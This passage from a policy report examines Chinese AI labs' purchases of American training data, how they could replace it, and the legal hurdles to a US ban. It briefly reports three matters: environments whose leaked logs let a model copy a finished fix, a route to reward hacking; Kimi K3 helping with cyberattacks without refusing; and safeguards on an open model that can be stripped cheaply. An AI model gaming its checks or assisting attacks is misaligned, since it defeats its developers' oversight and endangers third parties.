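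The 5% estimate is almost a year old and probably too low. Mercor's engineers suspect that Qwen3.6 was trained much more heavily for agent work than Qwen3.5. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot used substantially more computing power for RL in Kimi K3.1 Pro than in Kimi K3, and trained across hundreds of kinds of task at once. Neither account gives an updated percentage.

Training on as much data as Chinese labs reportedly buy would take a lot of RL. If a lab spent the average of $83 million a year on tasks at $1,000 each, it would have 83,000 tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, training on them would cost about $200 million. Alibaba or Tencent could afford this, but it would be an enormous sum for Moonshot or Z.ai. The smaller labs probably buy much less than the average, or buy simpler material that takes little computing power to train on.

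### The labs' own accounts of their data

Moonshot and Z.ai have both described their training data in some detail. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot explains how it made training data for tool use. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more. Models then wrote tasks for these tools, each with a rubric, and attempted them in a simulation. Another model graded the attempts, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for training.

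Z.ai is more open about outside help. It writes in *GLM-5* (2026) that it developed maths and science questions with "external annotation vendors". It doesn't name them there, and they could be Chinese.

| Material | Moonshot, for Kimi K2 | Z.ai, for GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science questions | Expert annotation, its own collection and open datasets | Open datasets and questions written with outside vendors |
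| Coding environments | Built from GitHub issues and proposed code changes | More than 10,000, built from GitHub issues |
| Other practice material | Simulated tools and model-written tasks | Model-written terminal tasks, search questions and a slide-making environment |
| Expert writing | Instructions and rubrics from its own data team | Human-written answers as examples of good style |

Z.ai built its slide-making environment around web pages that a program can display and check for layout faults. This matters for the claim about Surge because it means that by early 2026 the lab could itself produce the skill that Kourabi and Patel cite as a sign of additional RL. Z.ai may still have bought such an environment for GLM-4.6 a few months earlier.

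The Kimi K2 report appeared in July 2025, before Kimi K2 Thinking, so it can't show what Moonshot bought for the later model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on answers generated by K2, K2 Thinking and several in-house specialist models, along with some human annotation. If Surge's environments did improve K2 Thinking, some of the benefit would have passed to K2.5 through those answers, and a ban imposed after the first purchase would not have undone it.

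Alibaba reported in spring 2025 that it had used earlier Qwen models to generate synthetic textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3, and just under 4,000 problems with checkable answers in the main round of RL for reasoning. This account is too old to show whether the coding environments Mercor reportedly sold to Alibaba were used to train the Qwen models of 2026. DeepSeek took at least some of its practice material for V3.2 from public code, extracting 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel.

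These accounts suggest that the labs made most of their environments themselves and used outside experts mainly for hard questions, but the accounts may be incomplete. Vendors' contracts may require secrecy, and Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, would be unwise to advertise an American supplier.

### Other reasons the models improved

GLM-5 is much bigger than its predecessors. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that GLM-4.5 has 32 billion active parameters (those used to process any given word) and was trained on 23 trillion tokens of text. For GLM-5 the figures are 40 billion and 28.5 trillion. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the product of the two, so GLM-5 took about 55% more. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, say computing power is arguably what matters most for progress in AI, and find that Chinese labs still rely on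 Nvidia chips for it.

Moonshot estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that a new design and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so it could reach a given level of performance with about 40% of the computing power. Purchased data could be part of the improved data recipe, but the estimate doesn't separate the effect of data from that of the other changes.

Small technical choices can also decide whether RL works at all, regardless of what data a lab has bought. GLM-5 saves computation by using only the 2,048 most relevant pieces of earlier text at each step. Z.ai found that the faster methods of picking them could give slightly different results on the same input, and that with these methods the model's performance collapsed after only a few steps of RL training. A slower method that always made the same choice fixed the problem.

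Synthetic data is another explanation for Chinese models' improvement, and models are getting better at producing it. In *AgentMercury* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to build simulated business environments from written briefs. Training raised the share of its environments that passed all 12 automatic checks from 3.3% to 83.3%. Giving the untrained model written instructions raised the share only to 20%. Passing these checks doesn't make synthetic tasks equal to expert ones, because an environment can pass and still lack the contradictions that an experienced accountant would think to plant.

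The labs can also learn directly from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. Z.ai used American models in a milder way for GLM-5. It looked for maths and science problems that GLM-4.7 usually got wrong but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Z.ai got more useful training questions this way, without necessarily copying the American models' answers.

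All of these changes happened at about the same time, so it is nearly impossible for an outsider to isolate the effect of purchased data. High scores on professional work don't help much to separate it out. On one of the leaderboards in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a model called Hy4, which appears to be Tencent's, scores 77.6%, against 84.2% for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Mercor is reportedly one of Tencent's suppliers, so the score could reflect Mercor's data, but a large company with plenty of chips and good engineers might have reached it without that data.

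The buyers are better placed to know, because they can compare models with and without the data, as 硅星人 described. A lab that keeps ordering after such tests probably finds that the data helps. Most likely, the data improves the models at office work and tool use, where Mercor's experiment found an improvement, and computing power and algorithms account for more of their general progress.

### The hacking data that Moonshot removed

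Moonshot has published one direct comparison of a model with and without a particular kind of data. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier writes that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in the RL mix. Before releasing the weights, the company removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

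Moonshot then gave two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

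Removing the security data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so the content of the data clearly mattered. But the full version had gained 57.2 points over K3, and removing the data erased only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the improvement remained, presumably because general coding skill and more RL are enough to make a model good at hacking.

The test may understate the effect. A model that already solves 90.5% of the tasks has little room to improve, so harder tasks might show a larger difference, and Moonshot's filters may have missed some security material. Moonshot also didn't say whether any of the removed data came from a vendor. Even so, the result suggests that banning sales of cybersecurity data alone would only modestly reduce a Chinese model's hacking ability if the lab could still buy ordinary coding environments.

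### Military and dual-use risk

There is no public evidence that Tencent received the cybersecurity data it asked for, or that any vendor sold environments for biology. But ChinaTalk's caution about the limits of coding tasks is less reassuring given Moonshot's comparison, in which Kimi kept most of its skill at exploiting flaws after the security tasks were removed. Mercor's reported sale of software-engineering environments to Alibaba could therefore slightly improve a Qwen model's hacking ability, even if every task was harmless.

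The risk is greater when the lab publishes the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser but helped with attacks without refusing, as The Decoder reports. Anyone can download such a model, including criminals, the Chinese military, and defenders who want to test their own software.

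Biology seems a smaller worry in the sales known so far. Mercor's consulting, banking and legal tasks produced no measurable gain on GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology, so more office data is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen. Environments in which a model designs experiments or interprets laboratory results would be more worrying. Kourabi and Patel report that American labs have been buying more in biology, so vendors may soon have more of this material to sell.

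Kourabi and Patel also mention environments for chip design. These have ordinary commercial uses, but selling one to a Chinese lab could help China design the processors that the United States refuses to export. The data on self-improving AI that Tencent asked for is another concern, because a model that speeds up AI research could improve all later models, whatever they are used for.

Office skills have some military value too. A model that can find $23,500 of misclassified legal fees would help an army reconcile its fuel accounts or notice that a supplier had billed it twice. But the benefit is small, and China's armed forces could get much of it from any good general-purpose model, including the American open models they can already download.

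## Whether Chinese labs could get the data elsewhere

A Chinese lab that lost its American vendors would keep the data it had already bought. It would also keep the environments it builds itself, which seem to make up most of its supply. To replace future purchases, it could turn to Chinese data companies, recruit experts directly, buy from vendors in a third country, or train on the outputs of American models. Chinese labs already do all of these to some extent. They could probably get enough data this way, but matching the best American environments would be harder.

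### Chinese data companies

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, toured Chinese labs in spring 2026. He had heard of American labs paying more than $10 million for a single environment, and asked whether Chinese labs bought the same products or had their own suppliers. His account of the trip, Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, reports that there were some Chinese suppliers, but the researchers he met thought their work relatively poor. The blogger tomwong001 uses nearly the same terms to describe labs preferring to build in-house, and probably relies on Lambert's trip, so the two accounts should count as one source.

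Researchers may not be the best people to ask about purchases, because Lambert noticed that many of them treated business questions as somebody else's job. His account also dates from early May, and Chinese data startups have attracted a lot of money since.

Osawa reported that one of these startups reached a $1 billion valuation on $30 million of orders. The Information filed that article under two company names, UniPat and Humanlaya, and it is not certain which one the figures describe. UniPat is a reasonable guess, because it was reportedly negotiating a round of about $300 million in September. The valuation is about 33 times the company's orders, whereas Mercor's $20 billion valuation is about ten times its annual revenue at June's rate. Investors are paying for expected growth, since $30 million is only 6% of what Chinese labs are said to spend with American vendors.

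UniPat has at least shown that it can organise experts. With Peking University, it built UniScientist, a 30-billion-parameter model, using research problems from more than 50 scientific fields. SuanNi's *How UniScientist Beats GPT‑5.4 on FrontierScience Benchmarks* reports that language models drafted the problems and specialists then spent one to two hours checking and annotating each one. The model scored 33.3% on a test of scientific research, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. UniScientist could also run code while it worked, so its score doesn't reflect the training data alone. A good physics problem is also a simpler product than a simulation of a law firm with 90 files and a planted error.

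Chinese vendors are not obviously cheaper, either. They typically charge about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a recording of a complete office task, while American vendors charge $200 to $2,000 per task. The two products differ, so the comparison is loose.

### Alibaba's and ByteDance's expert platforms

The largest labs can also recruit professionals directly, without vendors. ByteDance launched a platform for this, Xpert, in 2025, and Alibaba followed with Siriser in January 2026. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by the magazine Rest of World, describes teachers, engineers, architects and composers doing this work in their spare time. They generally earn 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for an assignment that can take several hours. An earlier Chinese report put pay for specialist assignments in finance, law and medicine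 at 300 to 1,000 yuan.

These rates are far below American ones. Some trainers at the top of the American market make $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

Xpert says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts. Mercor was paying around 30,000 people in February, according to Advisor Perspectives. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Xpert's includes everyone it has recruited, and many of them may do little work. But Xpert doesn't seem short of workers. Its contributors complained that others took tasks before they could open them. ByteDance could presumably get more work done quickly by posting more tasks.

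China's weak economy makes it easier to recruit people there to produce training data. Youth unemployment reached 17.9% in July. One architect in Shenzhen said her income had halved in five years as government spending on infrastructure weakened. She now spends her evenings on the platform TalentsAI, showing a model how to write building proposals and analyse a project's profitability.

The architect said every task had to come from her actual work. This could make the material very good, because real projects contain awkward details that Mercor's professionals had to invent. But the platforms' operators can reject a submission and refuse to pay for it, so contributors have little reason to spend extra time on a task that might earn nothing. Contributors paid by the task are also tempted to paste in a chatbot's answer, a problem that American vendors have too.

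Experience also matters. China Daily (2025) profiled a 23-year-old finance graduate at a major technology company in Shenzhen who trains a model to reason like an expert in his subject. The professionals who built Mercor's APEX-Agents suite had nearly 13 years' experience on average. A recent graduate can check a growth rate, but is less likely than a senior banker to know which documents to distrust.

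The assignments that Novaknown describes are mostly worked examples, such as a proposal, a piece of legal advice or a judgment, with the steps explained. To turn one into an RL environment, engineers still have to build the software, write the grader and test both. Chinese labs have plenty of good programmers, and American tools to help them. All the developers Lambert spoke to mentioned building software with Claude, although Anthropic nominally bars its use in China.

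Smaller labs might benefit from these platforms too. Under Siriser's terms, Alibaba can sell what contributors submit without asking them again or paying them more. Moonshot or Z.ai could therefore buy data from Alibaba, though their purchases would show a competitor what they were working on.

### State support

The Chinese government plans for training data. On 3 June 2026 its National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in annotation. It named two tasks, writing examples that teach a model how to respond and scoring a model's outputs for reinforcement learning. These tasks make up much of what Mercor and Surge sell.

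The administration announced a plan that same month for validated national training datasets by 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. The plan covers manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. The datasets will come too late to help a lab that loses its vendors in 2027, and public bodies may be poor judges of what a particular model needs. However, the plan does include finance and healthcare, which are among the fields where labs now pay most for experts.

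The government is partly concerned about a shortage of ordinary text. Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content, while English makes up nearly half, and WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside developers. This shortage mainly affects pre-training, and American data vendors do little to relieve it, so banning their sales would hardly make it worse.

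China has more experience organising routine labeling. Wu, Muldoon and Xia, in *Global data empires* (2025), studied the industry from 2019 to early 2024 and interviewed 192 people. They found that American companies send much of their annotation abroad, while Chinese companies keep it in-house or send it to smaller inland cities. Local governments there often help run the labeling centres. Most of the annotators were middle-aged women, disabled workers or interns from vocational schools.

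Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay from the same research, describes one such centre. A community of relocated villagers gave a large technology company three years of free rent, followed by subsidies. When orders ran out, the local employment bureau ran training sessions and paid workers 50 yuan a day to attend, so that they would stay for the next rush. Accuracy at company-owned centres could reach 97% to 98%, higher than at most outside suppliers.

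Workers in these centres largely drew boxes around cars and cut up recordings. The centres can readily replace whatever basic labeling Chinese labs buy from American vendors, but being good at this work does not qualify someone to write a rubric for a merger. For expert work, the centres are useful because they have experience running large annotation projects and checking the results, and because officials are willing to pay for idle time.

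### Vendors and workers in other countries

Appen, one of the oldest data-labeling companies, is Australian and serves Chinese model builders. The Information presents this work as a response to unreliable demand, since AI companies periodically cut their spending on labeling and vendors look for customers elsewhere. Other foreign vendors have the same incentive, and a ban on American sales to Chinese labs would give them a chance to win those customers.

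For routine work, labs could also hire people in countries such as Kenya, where wages are low and many people speak English. Wu and colleagues cite pay of little more than a dollar an hour at outsourcing centres that serve American and European companies. Expert work would cost more, but an experienced accountant in Nairobi or Manila still charges much less than one in New York.

Chinese companies have been reluctant to send labeling work abroad because they fear leaks. Labeling instructions show what a company is trying to build, which is a large part of why the companies in Sixth Tone's account chose inland China over cheaper countries. The same fear would apply to a custom order from Appen, but much less to a finished dataset, because buying one reveals little beyond the buyer's interest in the subject.

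Some knowledge is harder to find outside the United States. A lab that wants its model to handle American tax returns needs people who know American tax law, most of whom are American. But a lab selling an office assistant to companies in Shanghai needs people who know Chinese tax law, and Siriser's contributors would know it better than Mercor's. Losing American vendors would therefore hurt Chinese labs most in products for foreign customers, and in subjects like coding and finance to the extent that American experts explain them better.

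### Answers from American models

Distillation is the cheapest substitute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and company and government documents, and found that it had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Some Chinese companies have built software to automate it. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives several examples.

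In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. At OpenAI's price at the time, $60 per million output tokens, the original answers would have cost about $1,500 if each ran to 5,000 tokens, which is less than a single expert task can cost. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

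Distillation is a good substitute for purchased demonstrations of tasks that leading models do well, but a poor one for new environments and for tasks at the limit of what any model can do. Suppose a lab wants its model to find the $23,500 of misclassified fees in Mercor's simulated law firm. If an American model can already do this, the lab can record that model's steps and train its own model to imitate them, instead of having an accountant write a demonstration. But it still needs the simulated firm for the American model to work in. If no American model can find the error, there is no correct attempt to record, so an expert has to establish the right answer.

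The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. That may be acceptable to a lab that is content to stay some months behind.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, purchased data cannot have been the main reason, and losing it would matter less than Dagher fears.

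American companies and lawmakers are also trying to stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. White notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. If these efforts succeeded, Chinese labs would need more data written by people, and a restriction on American vendors would hurt them more. A ban on data sales alone would push them further towards distillation.

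### Faults in Chinese environments

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said quality control is the main limit on growth for American environment companies too. Limited evidence suggests that Chinese companies do worse.

CMLKevin and Sun base their criticism of domestic vendors partly on conversations with the labs' employees, some of whom take their courses. They are also looking for money and partners for a project to audit these environments, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

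Their most concrete evidence is the leaks in Xiaomi's MiMo environments, where a model may be able to copy a finished bug fix from the log of code changes. The leaks suggest that a large company with capable engineers published the environments without a routine check. They don't show that a vendor was at fault, because Xiaomi may have built the environments itself. The two thirds of environments with leaks aren't necessarily worthless, since engineers can fix them fairly easily by deleting the later entries from the log once someone notices the problem.

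CMLKevin and Sun attribute the faults to the labs' priorities. Project leaders want their senior researchers working on new capabilities, and many people see any delay to the development cycle as too expensive. Lambert, by contrast, admired Chinese researchers' willingness to do unglamorous work to improve the final model, and found that many of them were students. Both accounts could be accurate, since a lab can have many students building environments and few experienced people checking them.

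If that is the cause, labs could correct it by moving staff. A ban might even prompt them to, because labs that could no longer buy tested environments would have more reason to test their own.

### The cost and time of replacement

The cost depends mainly on how much expert time each task needs. This estimate assumes that Chinese labs spend $200 million a year with American vendors, which the evidence supports more easily than $500 million, and that all of it buys tasks at $1,000 each, so they would need 200,000 new tasks a year. It also assumes that a Chinese professional earns 500 yuan for four hours' work, or about $150 for a full day, and that pay makes up two thirds of the total cost, the same as its share of Mercor's revenue.

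| Method | Expert time per task | Cost per task | Cost of 200,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models draft the task and an expert checks it, as at UniPat | 2 hours | $56 | $11 million |
| Experts build the task by hand, as for APEX-Agents | 2.7 days | $600 | $120 million |
| A lab buys recordings of complete office tasks at Chinese market prices | Included in the price | $1,500 | $300 million |

Mercor's professionals spent at least 1,280 days on the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, which works out to 2.7 days per task. Ordinary training tasks probably take less time. A $1,000 price leaves about $670 for pay, or $31 an hour over 2.7 days, and few American bankers would work for that. Either most training tasks take much less time or the vendor sells each one several times.

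If lost purchases were $500 million, every total in the table would be two and a half times as large. The totals exclude the simulated software. A hundred copies of complex products like Slack would add $30 million at American prices, and probably less in China.

Poor quality could cancel the savings on wages. If a lab had to throw away two thirds of its hand-built tasks, each usable one would cost $1,800, well above the American price. Undetected faulty tasks would cost even more, because the lab would also waste computing power training on them.

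The need for expert labour would slow Chinese labs less than one might expect. Building 200,000 tasks by hand would take about 530,000 days of expert work. If a fifth of Xpert's 50,000 recruits worked one day a week, they would finish in about a year. If models drafted the tasks and the experts only checked them, the same people could finish in five weeks.

Organising the work and getting the graders right would take longer. Labs could replace preference comparisons and ordinary coding tasks within weeks, since they already make both. Expert tasks with good rubrics might take six months to a year. Judging by Mercor's advertising, customers normally wait about six months for a custom order, and a new team would probably have to redo much of its first batch. Large simulated workplaces with dependable graders could take one to two years. Mercor took about three years to reach its present size,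 but Chinese companies can copy methods that it and others have worked out.

These estimates are guesses from a few comparable cases, and the longer ones could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They cover how long it would take to replace the supply, not how far Chinese models would fall behind. In the meantime, a lab would keep training on its existing data, its own environments and distilled answers. If purchased data mostly improves office work and tool use, a year's disruption might leave a Chinese model a few months behind in those skills and hardly behind in mathematics.

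### Whether a ban would speed up Chinese vendors

Opponents of restriction warn that a ban would bring funding to Chinese competitors, but investors were already funding them before Dagher proposed his rule. By January 2026, Chinese venture capital firms were trying to set up data companies that could serve local labs more cheaply than Western ones. By September, Alibaba, reportedly a Mercor customer, was expected to lead UniPat's new funding round.

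Investors are also funding data companies in neighbouring fields. Kaiwang Data, which collects and labels recordings for training robots and self-driving cars, raised more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million), according to TechNode. A fund from Beijing's E-Town development zone was one of three lead investors, and several robotics companies took part. Kaiwang doesn't compete with Mercor for office tasks, so its success is only indirect evidence that Chinese labs could get that data elsewhere. But it shows that public funds and future customers are willing to fund a domestic data industry.

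China will therefore probably have serious data vendors whether or not Washington acts. This weakens the warning but does not refute it. Some of the autumn's investors may have been betting on a ban, which the Forbes investigation had made more likely. A ban would also bring the young companies customers, which a company with a $1 billion valuation and $30 million of orders has much more trouble finding than investors.

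The vendors' gains would depend on how strongly the labs preferred to build in-house. Lambert says Chinese technology companies generally want to own whatever they depend on, so Alibaba and ByteDance might respond to a ban by expanding Siriser and Xpert before placing large outside orders. Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer people to spare and would be more likely to buy from the vendors.

A ban would also give Chinese vendors harder work. At present, a Chinese lab can send its most difficult orders to an American company and simpler ones to a local startup. Under a ban, the startup would get the difficult orders too, and would probably learn more from them, even if it did the first one badly.

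## Whether a restriction could be written and enforced

Chinese labs could replace most of what they buy from American vendors, but losing those vendors might still delay them by months. A restriction would cause that delay only if it stopped the sales. The drafters would have to define training data without covering every textbook and computer program. They would also have to stay within the president's powers or go through Congress, and deal with buyers whose invoices go to Singapore.

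### Four designs

| Design | What it would cover | Who would enforce it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagher's extension of the Data Security Program | Data made to order for listed Chinese developers | Justice Department | Finished datasets |
| A Commerce Department licence | Software and technical information going to Chinese labs | BIS | Most expert-written text; work done entirely abroad |
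| A condition on government contracts | Vendors that want federal work | The agencies that sign the contracts | Vendors with no federal contracts |
| A narrow rule for cybersecurity and biology | Training data in those fields | Probably BIS | Office tasks and ordinary coding |

Dagher wants the president to sign a new order under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, declaring that supplying AI development services to China and other "countries of concern" is a national security emergency. The Justice Department would then write a rule with two lists, which it could update. One list would name kinds of data, from experts' written reasoning to RL environments, and the other would name Chinese AI developers. American vendors could not sell anything on the first list to any developer on the second.

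For every other customer, the vendor would have to establish who owns the company and what it will train with the data, and would be liable if it ignored obvious signs of a link to a Chinese lab. For example, if a two-month-old company in Dubai ordered 2,000 tasks on Chinese company law, in Mandarin, and paid from a Hong Kong account, the company's Dubai registration would not excuse the vendor.

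The existing program has some of the rules a restriction would need. It treats a company as Chinese if Chinese companies own at least half of it, wherever it is registered. An American who sells bulk personal data to a foreign buyer that isn't Chinese must forbid the buyer to pass it on to a Chinese one, and must report suspected breaches within 14 days. The civil penalty under IEEPA is the greater of about $378,000 per violation (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

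The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could instead add RL environments to its list of controlled items and require a licence to send them to any Chinese lab. Export controls continue to apply after a sale, so a buyer in Singapore would need its own licence to forward the files to Beijing. But Congress gave BIS authority over goods, software and technology, and a file of tax answers is probably none of these. BIS cannot solve this by rewriting its regulations, because the statute defines technology.

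Vendors could also move the work to China, beyond the reach of the export rules. Hovde describes Sapien, a San Francisco data company that employs many labelers in China, where the government often offers such firms cheap loans and office space. Dagher's rule would handle such moves better, since IEEPA lets the government regulate what American companies do abroad. The Data Security Program also forbids Americans to direct a banned sale through a foreign subsidiary.

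McCaul's condition on government contracts has a partial precedent. The 2024 defense authorization act requires certain consulting firms to certify that they don't also work for specified Chinese clients, or to give the Pentagon a plan for managing the conflict. A version for data vendors would have to cover the whole corporate group, or a vendor could put its Army work in one subsidiary and its Tencent work in another. Lying on the certificate could violate the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. An employee who sues on the government's behalf can receive 15% to 30% of the amount recovered.

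The narrow rule would cover tasks such as exploiting software flaws or designing experiments on dangerous pathogens. The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee gives a reason for such a rule. In September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in computing.

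BIS already controls some intrusion software and some technology for handling pathogens, so a rule on training data would extend familiar categories. The difficulty is deciding which tasks belong in them. A task that trains a model to repair a flaw in a web server also teaches it to recognise the flaw. If the rule left such tasks out, it would do little about hacking, since Moonshot's model kept most of its new skill after the company removed the security data.

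### The Berman Amendment

Dagher's design depends on IEEPA, which has an exemption that may protect much of this trade. The exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, denies the president the power to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress passed it in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries.

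The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, at first read the exemption as covering physical things. Its announcement, quoted in the sanctions-law reference note *515.206 Exempt transactions (1999, Cuba)*, authorised dealings related to "tangible informational materials". Congress broadened the law in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. The law's examples now include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. According to a companion note, *Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials*, the statute does not limit what can count, although OFAC has excluded some categories by regulation.

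OFAC's most important limit is that the exemption does not cover works "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". It also doesn't cover substantive changes to an existing work. An American can therefore sell a finished engineering textbook to a customer in Iran, but needs permission to write one at the customer's request. Publishers fought OFAC over these limits for years, as *Note Guidance and Rulings Informational Materials* recounts. In 2003, OFAC told an engineering society that editing papers by Iranian authors could require a licence. Publishers sued the following year, and OFAC then issued a general permission for most such work.

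The leading case on the timing rule is *United States v. Amirnazmi*, which a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided in 2011. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, had supplied Iranian companies with software for planning chemical production, along with related services. The court upheld his conviction and OFAC's distinction between finished works and works made to order, partly by deferring to the agency's reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. The decision still stands, but a court elsewhere could now interpret the exemption independently and reach a different result.

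### Custom orders and finished datasets

Custom data fits OFAC's distinction well. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, Sean Cai describes labs that already have their own environments and ask vendors for records of reasoning made to the labs' specification. Those records don't exist when the lab signs the contract. Dagher says a rule aimed at the sale of data as a service would avoid the Berman Amendment, and he is probably right about orders like these.

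Off-the-shelf data is harder to restrict because the vendor makes the dataset before it has a buyer and sells the same files to everyone, much as a publisher sells a book. Dagher's rule would not cover these sales, since it applies to data made to a customer's specification. That is a large omission, given the size of catalogues like Mercor's.

Vendors could also move custom work into the exempt category. If Tencent mentions in a meeting that its model is bad at consolidated accounts, a vendor can build 500 tasks on the subject, add them to its catalogue and sell them to Tencent a month later. A prosecutor might find emails proving the tasks were made to order, but a careful vendor wouldn't write such emails. It would be easier to stop vendors from adapting an existing dataset for a Chinese customer, because OFAC's rules already treat alterations as outside the exemption.

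Dagher could extend his rule to finished datasets, but calling their sale a service would not be enough. In 2020, the first Trump administration used IEEPA to ban app stores and hosting companies from providing services to TikTok, arguing that it was regulating business services and not the videos. Federal judges in *Marland v. Trump* and *TikTok v. Trump* blocked the bans for indirectly restricting informational materials, and a vendor would certainly cite both cases.

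The Justice Department has a better argument in the Data Security Program itself. Dagher attributes the program's legal basis to its focus on services, but the rule also defines informational materials as expressive works and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Under that definition, a grading program or a simulated ledger is functional even if the vendor finished it before the sale, while a banker's two-page explanation of how to value a company is expressive even if the buyer wants it only to adjust a model's weights. A rule on finished RL environments would therefore have a fair chance in court, but the chances of a rule on written demonstrations would be poor. No appeals court appears to have tested the definition yet.

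### Export-control law and new legislation

Switching from IEEPA to export-control law would not remove the problem, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce no authority to control items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. A vendor that sends plain text to Zhipu therefore has a second defence, in addition to the argument that tax answers are not technology.

The exemption does not protect exports that older export law controlled for reasons of national security, nonproliferation or counterterrorism. An expert's instructions for making advanced chips don't become exempt just because they are in a document. Congress has since repealed most of that older law, so it is debatable whether a new control on ordinary professional data could rely on the same exception. The government would have a much easier case for controlling data on cyberattacks or pathogens.

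Congress could settle this by passing a statute that expressly covers finished datasets, since the Berman Amendment limits what the president can do under existing law. After courts blocked the 2020 bans on TikTok, Congress passed a law against the app in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A condition on government contracts would also avoid the Berman Amendment, because it comes from the government's power over its own purchases.

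### The First Amendment

A new statute would still have to respect freedom of speech. An American vendor or one of its experts could challenge it under the First Amendment, but a Chinese lab outside the United States could not, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights.

Opponents of a restriction would start with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, because drug companies used them for marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down and treated creating and sharing information as speech. If a table of prescriptions has that protection, an accountant's written reasoning presumably does too, and being paid for it doesn't remove the protection.

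The government would reply that it is regulating what the data does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about posting encryption programs online, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at the program's function. Courts judge such laws by an intermediate test, which requires the government to have an important interest and not to restrict substantially more speech than it needs to. The government's argument fits an RL environment, which runs on the buyer's machines and is close to the DVD program, better than it fits a set of legal memos, which is closer to a book.

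Courts can uphold restrictions even on advice in plain words on national security grounds. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, although the plaintiffs wanted to teach them peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The Court reasoned that any expert help frees a group's resources for violence, which resembles Dagher's point about Chinese labs having to spend their own labour on replacements. But a court might not extend that reasoning to Alibaba, a company with hundreds of millions of ordinary customers.

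Recent litigation over the International Criminal Court matches Dagher's wording more closely. A 2025 executive order under IEEPA barred Americans from providing "services" to the court's sanctioned prosecutor. Two human-rights advocates sued. The ACLU (2025), representing them, argued that the order restricted speech based on its content, because a statement's legality depended on whether it served the prosecutor. The government called the burden on speech incidental and unrelated to content. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement against the plaintiffs, finding that the order probably restricted more speech than necessary.

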